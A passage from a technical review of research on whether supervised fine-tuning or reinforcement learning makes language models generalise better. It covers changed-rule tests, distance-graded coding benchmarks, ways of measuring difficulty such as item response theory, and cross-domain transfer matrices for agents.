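Lin and colleagues then gave the models prompts with the new rule but scored the answers by the old one. On this "fake" version of Sokoban, Qwen scored 0.93 and Llama 0.90, close to their scores on the trained version (0.98 and 0.92). The models could still solve the puzzles but answered in the old rule's vocabulary. Llama showed the same pattern in the card game, scoring 0.68 on the fake version and 0.71 on the trained one. Qwen, however, scored 0.01 on the fake card game and still solved about a quarter of hands when the face cards counted as 5 or 7, so its failures in the card game need another explanation.

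The researchers made two changes to the SFT data. They varied the rules, giving the Sokoban commands random names in each example and using several sets of card values, always stated in the prompt. They also replaced bare answers with reasoning traces. The table gives Qwen's success rates, with ranges where there were several tests:

| Training | Sokoban, trained commands | Sokoban, new commands | Cards, trained values | Cards, face cards worth 5 or 7 | Cards, face cards worth 11 to 13 |
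|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 0.98 | 0 | 0.61 | 0.23–0.25 | 0.06–0.07 |
| SFT, varied rules | 0.91 | 0.84–0.92 | 0.78 | 0.70–0.71 | 0.07–0.09 |
| SFT, reasoning traces | 1.00 | 0.22–0.80 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85–0.86 |
| SFT, both changes | 1.00 | 0.97–1.00 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.89–0.90 |
| RL | 0.90 | 0.55–0.76 | 0.93 | 0.80–0.87 | 0.80–0.82 |

Varied rules almost completely fixed the problem in Sokoban. They helped in the card game when the face cards were worth 5 or 7, but made hardly any difference when the values were above 10. The model needed reasoning traces for those hands. Chu and colleagues used only values above 10, so their card test combined an unfamiliar rule with unfamiliar numbers.

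SFT with both changes scored higher than RL on every changed-rule test, for both Llama and Qwen. It also did better on most of the harder puzzles. On a larger Sokoban grid with two boxes, Qwen scored 0.40 after SFT with both changes, 0.19 after SFT on answers only, and 0.10 after RL. The exception was Llama with five cards instead of four, where RL scored 0.37 and the best SFT run scored 0.23.

Penalising the model during SFT for moving too far from the base model was a weaker remedy. For Llama, the strongest penalty on parameter changes raised scores with new Sokoban commands from 0 to between 0.48 and 0.67, but lowered the score with the trained commands from 0.92 to 0.77.

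These results refute the claim that SFT by its nature can't carry a skill over to a new rule. They are weaker evidence that SFT is as good as RL, for several reasons:

- The reasoning traces came from a Qwen3-8B model that Lin and colleagues had first trained with RL on the same tasks. They sampled 16 responses per problem and kept the correct ones, so the best SFT models were imitating an RL model.
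- The RL baseline was poor in places. Llama reached only 0.43 on the trained version of Sokoban, and the Sokoban reward was for matching an expert's next move, not for solving the puzzle.
- There was no comparison of RL with and without varied rules, although varied rules might help RL too.
- The researchers picked each method's best checkpoint by its average on the reported tests, which makes all the scores somewhat optimistic.

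Later studies also attribute much of the difference to the training conditions. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, point out that Chu and colleagues used no long reasoning traces. In their own experiments, transfer after SFT depends on the length of training, the quality of the solutions and the strength of the base model. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, report that SFT can match RL outside mathematics when it uses as many rollouts.

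### One problem at five distances

Changing a rule tests transfer at a single distance from the training problems. In *The Generalization Spectrum*, Zhang and colleagues measure how transfer declines as tests get further from one training problem, which they call a seed.

One of their seeds is about a player who must cross a maze with two rows and many columns, from the top left to the bottom right. Cells turn into lava or back into floor one at a time, and after each change the program must print whether a route exists. The way is blocked only if a lava cell in one row is directly or diagonally next to a lava cell in the other, so a program can count such pairs, update the count after each change, and print "Yes" whenever it is zero.

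The seed and its four variants illustrate the benchmark's five levels:

- **D0:** the maze problem itself, solved in Python, as in training.
- **D1:** the same problem, solved in C++.
- **D2:** a maintenance trolley on two parallel railway lines, whose segments close and reopen. The input, output and tests are those of the maze, so the same program solves it.
- **D3:** cities connected by roads and bus routes, where the program must find the smallest number of buses for a journey. This is also a graph problem, but counting blocked pairs doesn't help.
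- **D4:** a network without loops that gains one extra link. The program must decide whether a path of exactly k links connects two points.

The benchmark has 256 transfer items, one variant of each of the 64 seeds at each level from D1 to D4. A language model wrote the D2 stories. Another language model checked them and solved each one without seeing the original, and its solution had to pass the original tests.

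An experiment without training provides a further check on D2. When Zhang and colleagues put the solved seed into the prompt, the base model's pass@1 was 0.65 on the seeds themselves and 0.63 at D2, so the new stories were evidently no obstacle to a model given the right solution. At D3 and D4, the solved seed lowered the model's scores, to 0.17 and 0.10.

Zhang and colleagues matched each seed to its D3 problem only by broad family, such as data structures, graph theory or mathematics, so the two may need entirely different algorithms. D4 problems have no deliberate link to their seeds, but 17.2% of them (11 of 64) share a category with the seed by chance. In the maze example, the D3 and D4 problems are both about paths in a network, so it is hard to see why the D4 problem should count as more distant.

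### The near-far gap and the choice of checkpoints

The benchmark's summary measure takes the normalised gain at each level and compares near tests with far ones:

near-far gap = average normalised gain at D1 and D2 − average normalised gain at D3 and D4

For example, one RL checkpoint has normalised gains of 39.0%, 13.6%, 12.3% and 16.8% on D1 to D4. Its near-far gap is 26.3 − 14.6, or about 12 percentage points. The corresponding SFT checkpoint has gains of 21.9%, 3.0%, −7.1% and −0.5%, and a gap of about 16 points.

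A large gap can mean either strong near transfer or worse performance on distant tasks, so gap size is not useful for ranking. SFT has the larger gap here because its results at D3 and D4 got worse. A later RL checkpoint has an even larger gap, about 30 points, but scores higher than this SFT checkpoint at every level.

Models also learn the seeds at different speeds under different training methods. If researchers compared only the final checkpoints, a method could look better at transfer just because its model had learned the seeds more thoroughly. Zhang and colleagues therefore saved checkpoints throughout training and compared those with equal scores on D0. They call this kind of matched budget "matched memorisation".

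However, models with equal D0 scores may not have memorised the seeds equally. A model can do better on the seeds by remembering their solutions or by getting better at programming in general, and only general improvement should show up at D4. The results below suggest that the two methods differed in this respect.

### Results at equal scores on the seeds

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small model its developer had already trained to reason. The table compares checkpoints that score about 0.6 on D0. Each score is pass@1, averaged over eight attempts per problem.

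| Training | Steps | D0 | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| RL (GRPO) | 170 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| SFT on reference solutions | 900 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| SFT on the model's own correct solutions | 250 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| GRPO with a hint naming the key idea | 60 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
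| GRPO with a pseudocode hint | 70 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.27 |

RL beat SFT on reference solutions at every level of transfer, but not throughout training. When each had a D0 score of about 0.4, SFT scored 0.41 at D1 and RL scored 0.34.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that RL converts memorised seeds into near transfer more efficiently than SFT. A rough calculation suggests instead that both methods carried the seed solutions over to C++ equally well, and that RL's lead came from better programming in general. RL gained 0.13 at D4, where remembering a seed can hardly help, so about 0.13 of its gain at the other levels may be general improvement. Subtracting this from its D1 gain of 0.30 leaves 0.17. SFT also gained 0.17 at D1, and nothing needs to be subtracted from that because it gained nothing at D4. The calculation assumes that general improvement is the same at every level, which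 may be wrong.

A model can succeed at D1 and D2 by recalling a particular solution, such as counting blocked pairs. A reasoning habit, such as checking boundary cases, would also help with unrelated problems, so D3 and D4 are more relevant to testing habits.

### Why SFT lost ground

One explanation comes from the C++ programs that failed to compile, which averaged 17.6% of D1 programs after SFT on reference solutions and 5.5% after RL. Zhang and colleagues think that imitating Python solutions written by someone else interfered with the model's C++.

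But compile errors can't be the whole explanation. SFT on the model's own correct solutions reduced them to 6.8%, close to the RL figure, yet its D1 score was no better than ordinary SFT's (0.40 and 0.41). Most of the programs that now compiled must have failed in some other way.

At D2, a common failure was choosing the wrong algorithm. Zhang and colleagues had a language model classify the failed attempts:

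| Attempts with the wrong algorithm | Base model | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| D0, original story | 116 | 44 | 62 |
| D2, new story | 177 | 125 | 172 |

SFT taught the model to pick a suitable algorithm for the original problems, but it lost almost all of this improvement when the story changed. The RL model kept part of its improvement. Under the theory that separates choosing a strategy from carrying it out, the SFT model had mostly learned to choose based on the problem's wording.

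The source of the SFT solutions made a large difference at the greater distances, D3 and D4. SFT on the model's own correct solutions scored 0.29 at D3 and 0.31 at D4, much closer to RL than to SFT on reference solutions. SFT on solutions written by another model, GPT-OSS-20B, scored only 0.17 and 0.14. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, scored 0.29 at D3, the same as SFT on the model's own solutions.

These results follow the order of the solutions' perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a model, with 1 meaning perfectly predictable. Perplexity was 1.30 for the model's own solutions, 2.51 for the reference solutions and 4.29 for GPT-OSS-20B's. As in the experiments of Lin and colleagues, much of the apparent difference between SFT and RL therefore depends on the data. RL's remaining advantage over SFT on the model's own solutions is clear at D1 (0.54 against 0.40) but small everywhere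 else.

### Hints speed up training

GRPO needs some successes to learn from, so Zhang and colleagues added a hint to each training problem to make successes more common. The hint was either the key idea or a pseudocode outline of the algorithm. With hints, the model reached a D0 score of 0.6 in 60 or 70 steps instead of 170.

Transfer to D1 and D2 stayed about the same. At D3 the hinted models scored 0.22 and 0.23, no better than the base model, while ordinary GRPO scored 0.33. At D4 the hinted models scored 0.29 and 0.27, while ordinary GRPO scored 0.35. Zhang and colleagues suggest that hints make correct attempts easier to find but make what the model learns specific to the hinted problem.

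The comparison looks different at equal numbers of steps. After 60 steps, ordinary GRPO scored only 0.41 at D0, and it scored 0.24 at D3 and 0.29 at D4. The model trained with key-idea hints for 60 steps scored 0.22 at D3 and 0.29 at D4. By then, hints had made the model much better on the seeds with little or no loss elsewhere. The D3 scores diverged later, to 0.21 after 110 steps with hints and 0.33 after 120 steps without them, while both models scored 0.30 at D4.

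So hints do seem to limit transfer at D3. The deficit at D4 appears only because the hinted models reached the chosen D0 score earlier, with less practice. A developer with a fixed number of steps would have done no worse at D4 by using hints.

### How well the far-transfer result holds up

The main experiment has only 64 problems per level, so a score near 0.35 could have a standard error of up to 0.06, depending on how much the success rate varies between problems. RL's lead over SFT on reference solutions, 0.14 at D3 and 0.13 at D4, is larger than that but needs confirmation.

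Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with 256 seeds and four times as many test items. RL kept its advantage at D1 and a smaller one at D2, but all methods scored about the same at D3 and D4. This undermines the finding that RL has a special advantage on more distant problems. The original, smaller test may have exaggerated the difference, or SFT may generalise better when it has more problems to learn from. The results also count against the idea that RL leads at D1 only through general improvement, because RL led at D1 but not at D4.

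They also repeated it on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and again describe the methods as converging at D3 and D4. The scores support this only in part. At a D0 score of about 0.5:

| | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| RL | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| SFT | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

The methods are close at D4, but RL leads by 0.07 at D3, as much as at D1 and more than at D2. The base model hardly ever solved a problem in C++, so for this model D1 changed the difficulty as well as the language.

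The baselines for the first model are not entirely settled either. The table for the experiments with solved examples in the prompt gives the base model 0.225 at D3 and 0.19 at D4, slightly lower than in the main results. With these lower figures, SFT on reference solutions would have gained 0.03 at D4 instead of nothing, and RL 0.16 instead of 0.13. The choice of baseline doesn't change the difference between RL and SFT, but it does affect whether SFT did any harm at D4.

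The problems' human difficulty ratings also rise with distance. The base model scores similarly at all five levels, but this doesn't fully separate the effects of difficulty and distance, because two sets of problems can have the same average success rate and still differ in how much training can improve it. If more of the D4 problems need an algorithm that the model doesn't know, gains will be smaller there regardless of distance.

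D4 is distant only from an individual seed. Its problems come from the same source and period as the seeds, passed the same filter for the base model's success rate, and also require a Python program that passes a set of tests. If competitive programming is treated as a single task family, D4 is an ordinary in-distribution test.

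## Harder instances of the trained task

To test a model on harder items from the trained task family, researchers first have to decide which items are harder, and the usual measures of difficulty often disagree.

### Three ways to define difficulty

Difficulty by construction is defined by the rules that generate a problem. An equation with six terms counts as harder than one with two, and a plan with ten steps as harder than one with three. Researchers can therefore set the difficulty level before any model tries the problem, and a program can generate any number of items at each level. However, this method assumes that bigger problems are always harder, which is not true. For example, 1000 × 1000 has more digits than 37 × 48 but is much easier.

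Human ratings of difficulty include the school grade a question was written for, an expert's judgement, and the number of contestants who solved a problem. They work for questions that have no obvious size, such as legal ones, but people and models find different things hard. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from ARC, a set of school science questions. A third-grade question about what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving was among the hardest tenth for language models, and two models with about 70 billion parameters got it wrong. An eighth-grade question about the drawbacks of dams was among the easiest tenth. *The Generalization Spectrum* also found that human ratings diverged from the base model's success rate.

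The third measure of difficulty is how often models fail. The simplest way to measure this is to sample several attempts at each problem from the base model and count the failures. This gives the difficulty for that model, but different problems may be hard for another model. Pooling results from many models gives a more general scale.

Kordi and colleagues compared such a pooled scale with human and constructed measures of difficulty, using rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the questions in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. Most correlations were weak. The number of reasoning steps had a correlation of 0.49 with model difficulty on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, but −0.08 on MATH, a set of competition problems. All the MATH questions came from the benchmark's highest difficulty level, which may have weakened the correlation. Even so, a difficulty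 ladder built by counting steps would have partly matched model difficulty on GSM8K but not on these MATH questions.

### Item response theory

Item response theory (IRT) comes from educational testing, where it places students and questions on a single scale. Kordi and colleagues treated language models as the students. In the one-parameter version, also called the Rasch model, each model j has an ability θⱼ and each question i has a difficulty βᵢ:

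P(model j answers question i correctly) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θⱼ − βᵢ))

Only the difference between ability and difficulty matters. If they are equal, the chance of success is 50%, and each additional point of ability multiplies the odds of success by e, or about 2.7. For two models and three questions, the formula gives:

| | Easy question (β = −1) | Medium question (β = 1) | Hard question (β = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
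| Weaker model (θ = 0) | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Stronger model (θ = 2) | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

In practice, researchers know neither the abilities nor the difficulties, so they estimate the values that best fit a table of right and wrong answers. Suppose 100 models, all with ability 0, answer two questions, and 80 get the first right but only 20 get the second right. The first question then has an estimated difficulty of −ln(0.8/0.2), or about −1.4, and the second about 1.4.

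Item response theory (IRT) is most useful when different models have answered different questions. If only strong models tried a question, its raw success rate would make it look too easy, and IRT corrects for that. If every model has answered every question, the one-parameter version ranks the questions in the same order as a count of correct answers, so it adds little for sorting a benchmark from easy to hard.

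Kordi and colleagues used data on 4,354 to 5,870 models per benchmark from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public collection of test results. The ranking of questions by difficulty was very stable, and a random quarter of the models gave almost the same order. Two newer models outside the data also scored lower on the questions ranked as harder.

The researchers also tried versions of IRT with more parameters, such as one for lucky guesses and one for a ceiling on success. The four-parameter version placed questions that no model could answer near the middle of the difficulty scale, because a low ceiling can explain universal failure just as well as high difficulty can, so they kept the one-parameter version.

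### Training on one level at a time

Early results on training with easy examples were encouraging. As Kordi and colleagues recount, Hase and colleagues (2024) found that models trained on easy data often did about as well on hard problems as models trained on hard data. Zhiqing Sun and colleagues (2024) were more cautious about models that generate solutions, but found that reward models, which score solutions, could generalise from easy problems to hard ones. If easy examples are enough, developers need fewer solutions to very hard problems.

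Pikus and colleagues (2025) found that GRPO gave the largest gains when they trained on the hardest examples. This is plausible because GRPO provides no training signal on problems that the model always solves.

To test transfer to both harder and easier questions, Kordi and colleagues divided each of six benchmarks into ten equal bins by IRT difficulty. The benchmarks were ARC, GSM8K, MATH, MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions in many subjects), BBH (varied reasoning tasks) and MuSR (questions about long stories such as murder mysteries). They used SFT to train seven Qwen and Llama models (1 to 14 billion parameters) on one bin at a time, and tested each trained model on the other nine bins.

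Gains were generally largest in the difficulty bins closest to the training data and shrank as the difference in difficulty grew, whether the test questions were harder or easier. When the difference was large, the trained models often did worse than the untrained ones. Models trained on the easiest MMLU-Pro questions did well on other easy questions but much worse on those of medium or higher difficulty. Training on the hardest BBH questions lowered scores on easy ones. Larger models scored higher but showed the same pattern.

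There were exceptions. ARC scores hardly changed whatever the training bin. On GSM8K, Qwen models improved across several levels, while Llama models mostly didn't.

These results contradict the idea that either easy or hard data alone is generally enough, but they are weaker evidence about reasoning habits. The example answers printed for ARC and BBH are a single letter or word, with no reasoning to imitate. The evaluation also limited each response to 256 tokens (short pieces of text), which could cut off a long derivation.

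The design also lacks an in-distribution test, because Kordi and colleagues trained on all the questions in a bin and had none of the same difficulty left for testing. Without that test, the flat ARC scores could mean either that the training didn't transfer or that it taught the models nothing useful. Some bins were also small. Each MuSR bin had about 76 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 6 points.

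Questions in different difficulty bins may also differ in the kind of task they pose. BBH contains many kinds of task, and if one kind is mostly easy and another mostly hard, training on the easy bin and testing on the hard one changes the task as well as the difficulty.

The choice of comparison may explain part of the disagreement with the earlier work. Suppose a model scores 30% on hard problems before training, 33% after training on hard data and 32% after training on easy data. Easy data then gives two thirds of the benefit of hard data, but the gain over the base model is only 2 points. Measuring against the base model, as Kordi and colleagues did, shows that both gains are small.

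### Larger problems, new combinations and new methods

Generated problems avoid some of these difficulties, because researchers can make one kind of problem harder and produce as many new items as they need. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, built a benchmark of this sort from 40 templates for mathematics problems. They set difficulty by construction, for example by the size of a matrix or the number of sides of a polygon. The benchmark has three splits:

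| Split | Training problems | Test problem |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Count the rectangles formed by the sides and diagonals of a regular octagon | Do the same for a regular 12-sided polygon |
| Compositional | Find the highest common factor of 21,385 and 2,961; separately, find the roots of a cubic polynomial | Find the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4 |
| Transformative | Count the five-letter words that can be made from three c's, two a's and two t's | Count the n-letter words that can be made from n − 1 copies each of a, b and c |

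The compositional problem requires the model to factorise the two polynomials into (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and (x² + 1)(x² − 4) and identify the common factor x² + 1. In the transformative example, a model can solve the training problem by going through the possible numbers of c's, but this becomes unmanageable for a general n. A shortcut is to count the 3ⁿ words that would be possible with unlimited letters and subtract the three that use the same letter n times, which gives 3ⁿ − 3.

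Only the exploratory split is a difficulty shift, because the other two change the procedure the model needs. The transformative problem isn't long once the solver sees the shortcut. A model that fails on it may still be able to solve larger versions of the problems it practised.

Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 1,000 problems for each type of generalisation. In the exploratory experiments, they trained on difficulty levels 1 and 2 and tested on level 3. On zebra puzzles, where the solver uses clues to work out who owns what, accuracy rose by 61 points at the trained levels and 53 points at level 3. In geometry, it rose by 31 points at the trained levels but by 8 points, about a quarter as much, at level 3.

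Highest common factor problems were harder still. Training on levels 1 and 2 raised accuracy at level 3 from 6% to 10%. Accuracy at level 5 stayed at 3%, even when training included levels 1 to 4. But in the arithmetic experiments by Zhang, Neubig and Yue, training on problems slightly too hard for the model also helped with longer ones. Sun and colleagues found no consistent relationship between the base model's accuracy and the size of the gain, so the base pass rate alone doesn't predict how far the benefits of training will extend.

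In the compositional experiments, the model learned the separate skills much better than their combinations. Its accuracy on problems about rotating polygons rose by nearly 70 percentage points from a base of 13%, but its accuracy on most combined problems rose by about 6 points or less. It did not improve on problems that combined common factors with polynomial roots. The two largest gains on combined problems were 7.5 and 15 points, and these shrank when the researchers replaced either skill with a related one.

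Accuracy on transformative problems, which need a different approach from the trained one, often stayed at 0%. The one notable gain, of 10 points, came from simple variants that the old method could still solve. In one setting, matrix rank, training raised accuracy on ordinary problems by 56 points but lowered accuracy on transformative problems from 70% to 40%. Practice had apparently made the model more likely to use the familiar method where it didn't work. Cheng and colleagues' theory of strategy choice predicts this kind of loss.

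OMEGA also includes evidence that harder problems can change how a model tries to solve them. Sun and colleagues examined incorrect answers to matrix-rank problems by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025. Explicit calculation fell from about 65% of the reasoning text at difficulty level 1 to below 40% at level 7, while the share of guesses about the answer rose. The remaining calculations were more accurate at the higher levels. Harder problems can therefore lower a model's score because it stops using a sound procedure, even if it could still carry out each step.

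### Separating the kind of question from its size

OMEGA's splits change the procedure and the difficulty at the same time, so you can't tell from them how much each contributes to a failure. A crossed design varies the two separately. *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) came close to this with questions about causal graphs. Each graph had ten variables with two possible values each, arrows showing which variables influenced which, and all the probabilities needed to answer the questions.

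A small example shows the three kinds of question. Suppose it rains on 30% of days, and the pavement is wet on 90% of rainy days and 20% of dry days.

- **Association:** the pavement is wet, so how likely is it that it rained? Rain and a wet pavement occur together on 27% of days, and a wet pavement without rain on 14%, so the answer is 0.27/0.41, or about 66%.
- **Intervention:** someone hoses the pavement, so how likely is it that it rained? Hosing doesn't affect the weather, so the answer is still 30%.
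- **Counterfactual:** someone slipped, so how likely is it that they would have slipped if the pavement had been dry? The model must first infer what the conditions were, then change one of them and calculate again.

The second axis is the number of variables that affect the answer. Lu and colleagues gave the models all the probabilities, which reversed the usual order of difficulty between the first two kinds of question. Association questions generally required more work because the model had to reason backwards from an observation.

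Sizes also can't be compared across kinds of question. A question with seven relevant variables is large for an association question but small for a counterfactual one. If researchers had matched the three sets by number of variables, they would have confounded the kind of question with its difficulty.

Lu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters on 8,000 questions of one kind (association, intervention or counterfactual) and tested them on all three kinds. When the test questions were of a different kind from the training questions, RL did better than SFT for the two larger models but not for the smallest. When they were of the same kind, RL did better for the two larger models on association and intervention questions but worse on counterfactual ones. RL's advantage tended to be greatest on questions with many relevant variables. Larger models generally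 lost less accuracy when the kind of question changed.

The comparison with SFT is not entirely fair, because the main SFT models learned to give the answer without any reasoning. The 32-billion-parameter model did better when prompted to reason before fine-tuning than it did after SFT on direct answers. Some of RL's lead may therefore come from writing out the steps. The smallest model lost that advantage during RL, when it stopped working through the probabilities and began to answer directly.

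The size axis is also a limited test of transfer, because the training questions included all sizes. The results show which questions a trained model can answer, but not whether it can handle questions larger than those it practised. A fully crossed test would, for example, train only on small association questions, then test on large association questions and on both small and large intervention questions.

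### Changing the representation

In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) rewrote planning problems without changing the procedure that solves them. In one problem, preparing a salad takes 30 minutes, the dressing takes 10, and serving takes 5. The salad and dressing can be prepared at the same time, so the shortest total time is 35 minutes.

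The researchers wrote each problem in ordinary language, as a graph with a time for each step, and as a Python function with its inputs. The answer is always the length of the longest path through the steps. They used GRPO and several kinds of SFT to train Qwen, Llama and Olmo models on one representation, then tested them on all three.

Training on graphs or code did not reliably improve results in ordinary language. GRPO produced the best scores in the trained representation but lost much of its advantage in the others. After graph training, a small Qwen model tended to add up all the times in a written problem. For a fishing trip, it answered 85 minutes instead of 80 because it counted buying a rod and buying bait as separate steps, though they could overlap.

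Lin and colleagues also compared transfer between representations with transfer from easy to hard problems. They report that training on easy problems could be enough to help with harder ones in the same representation, while transfer between representations worked better with a mixture of data. For these planning tasks, transfer between representations therefore seems to have been harder. This may not hold elsewhere, because it depends on the size of each change, and there is no common scale for comparing a change from graphs to sentences with a change from five steps to ten.

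Further training revealed some transfer that the immediate tests had missed. These are the accuracies of the smallest Qwen model on problems in ordinary language:

| Training with GRPO | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Language, 40 steps | 0.538 |
| Language, 80 steps | 0.698 |
| Graphs, 40 steps, then language, 40 steps | 0.782 |
| Code, 40 steps, then language, 40 steps | 0.382 |
| Language, 40 steps, then graphs, 40 steps | 0.431 |

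Training for 40 steps on graphs and then 40 on language produced better results than 80 steps on language alone, and the difference was statistically significant. The model had evidently learned something from the graphs that it could use only after some practice with language. Code had the opposite effect, and training on graphs after language undid some of the progress. A test given immediately after training can therefore underestimate what a model has learned, but it is still the right way to test whether a habit transfers without further practice.

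### Small grids and large grids

Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, tested a difficulty shift in both directions. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow a hidden rule, such as joining separate bars into a stack, and the model must apply the rule to a new grid. The same generators produced small grids (up to 15 × 15) and large ones (above 16 × 16), so the rules stayed the same while the size changed.

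They used SFT on 123 kinds of puzzle, with 50 examples of each. The table gives the percentage of grids that each model got entirely right:

| Model | Small → small | Small → large | Large → large | Large → small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.5 | 24.3 | 65.0 | 51.4 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 53.1 | 12.7 | 42.4 | 36.4 |
| T5Gemma | 64.4 | 5.9 | 33.9 | 45.0 |

Scores collapsed when models trained on small grids were tested on large ones. They fell much less when models trained on large grids were tested on small ones, and T5Gemma scored higher on the small grids than on the large ones it was trained on.

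These figures exaggerate the asymmetry, because large grids are harder for every model. The scoring alone could cause some of this. If a model gets each cell right 99.9% of the time, independently, it completes about 90% of 10 × 10 grids but only 67% of 20 × 20 grids. A fairer comparison keeps the test fixed and changes the training. Training on the wrong size then costs:

| Model | Points lost on large grids | Points lost on small grids |
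|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 40.7 | 17.1 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 29.7 | 16.7 |
| T5Gemma | 28.0 | 19.4 |

All three models still lose more going from small to large than from large to small, but the gap is much smaller, especially for T5Gemma. Nishat and colleagues didn't estimate how much results vary between training runs, so T5Gemma's gap is uncertain.

The results on transfer from large puzzles to small ones seem to conflict with those of Kordi and colleagues, who found that training on hard data helped little on easy questions, but the two studies define difficulty differently. A large grid usually involves the same operation as a small one on more cells, so practice on it also covers the components of the smaller puzzle. A science question that most models get wrong may not contain easier questions as parts.

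### Matching test sets by pass rate

Together, these studies support using the base model's pass rate to match the difficulty of near-OOD and far-OOD items to that of in-distribution items in transfer tests. Human ratings and problem size are not reliable for this, because the same school grade or number of variables can correspond to a different difficulty in each set.

Researchers can apply the rule before training by sampling several attempts at each problem in a large pool and selecting problems with similar pass rates for each test. The difficulty-shift set has to be harder, so it needs its own matched questions. If the base model solves 40% of short equations and 10% of long ones, researchers should choose ordinary legal questions that it solves about 40% of the time and hard ones that it solves about 10% of the time. A smaller gain in law is then less likely to simply reflect a difference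 in difficulty.

Researchers should match sets of items on the full distribution of the base model's per-item pass rates, because two sets with the same average can respond differently to the same training. Suppose the base model solves each item in one set 25% of the time, while in another set it always solves a quarter of the items and never solves the rest. If training multiplies the odds of success on each item by 10, the average pass rate rises from 25% to about 77% on the first set and stays at 25% on the second.

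Even then, equal pass rates can have different causes. A model may fail on an equation because it makes a slip and on a medical question because it doesn't know a drug's side effects. Checking its work can fix the slip but can't supply the missing fact. A model that guesses at random on four-option questions has a pass rate of 25%, the same as a model with a real but unreliable ability that solves a quarter of a set of open questions. Matching pass rates can't separate these cases, so researchers have to look at the failed attempts too.

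The match also holds only for the model whose pass rates the researchers used. With another base model, the legal questions might be much easier than the equations, and the researchers would have to select the items again.

Selecting items for their low measured pass rates also introduces an error. A model with a true pass rate of 25% on an item will fail eight attempts in a row about 10% of the time. So some of the selected items will be easier than their measured pass rates suggest, and their scores will rise on the next test without any training. The base score should therefore come from new attempts made after the selection.

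Strictly matching tasks by difficulty can also leave an unusual sample of the distant domain. If the base model already solves most of a medical test, only the test's hardest questions will match a difficult set of equations, and some of those may be hard only because the answer key is wrong. Kordi and colleagues found that five questions in the hardest bin of GSM8K, just under 4%, were mislabelled. That is too few to explain the difficulty of the whole bin, but better reasoning would not raise the score on those five.

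## Training on some domains and testing on others

With tests of similar difficulty in several domains, researchers can train a model on one domain at a time and see what happens in the others. The results form a transfer matrix, in which each row is a training domain, each column is a test domain, and each cell gives the change in score from the base model. Here is an invented example for a base model that scores 40% on all three tests, with changes in percentage points:

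| Training data | Equations | Scheduling | Contract law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equations | +30 | +15 | +1 |
| Scheduling | +3 | +25 | +5 |
| Contract law | −8 | +2 | +20 |

The diagonal from top left to bottom right shows the in-distribution results. All three are large, so the model learned something in each training run that could transfer.

Transfer between equations and scheduling is asymmetric. Training on equations adds 15 points in scheduling, 60% of the gain from training on scheduling itself. Training on scheduling adds 3 points in equations, 10% of the 30-point gain from training on equations itself. Training on contract law interferes with equations, lowering the score by 8 points.

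Reading down the columns also helps. If every kind of training raises one test score by a similar amount, the cause may be something models learn in every run, such as giving the answer in the format the scorer expects.

A leave-one-family-out test trains on every task family except one and tests on the missing one, repeating this for each family. This is closer to what developers do, because they usually train on all the data they have and want to know how the model will handle new tasks. The result can't be worked out from the matrix. For example, training on equations and contract law together might raise the scheduling score by only 4 points, either because the contract questions interfere or because a fixed training budget halves the number of equations.

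Both designs are experiments, because the researchers choose the training data and keep everything else the same. A difference larger than the usual variation between runs therefore shows an effect of the training data, but only for that training recipe and base model.

### Agents that got worse everywhere else

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, filled in a matrix for agents, which are models that act step by step in an environment. They used four text environments:

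- **ALFWorld:** household tasks, such as finding two knives and putting them in a drawer.
- **WebShop:** a simulated online shop, where the agent must buy a product that fits a request.
- **Sokoban:** the box-pushing puzzle, described by coordinates.
- **SciWorld:** laboratory tasks, such as finding out whether an unknown substance conducts electricity.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, and a score of zero can't fall. The researchers therefore prepared a better starting model with SFT on expert SciWorld demonstrations and model-generated attempts at ALFWorld and WebShop. They then ran GRPO in one environment at a time for 150 steps, with three random seeds. The first row below gives success rates before RL, and the others give changes in percentage points:

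| | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 21.9% | 38.3% | 14.1% | 18.0% |
| RL on ALFWorld | +60.6 | −7.8 | −4.3 | −8.0 |
| RL on WebShop | −4.9 | +28.7 | −5.1 | −4.2 |
| RL on Sokoban | −1.9 | −4.3 | +35.7 | −5.0 |
| RL on SciWorld | −2.1 | −2.5 | −2.1 | +20.2 |

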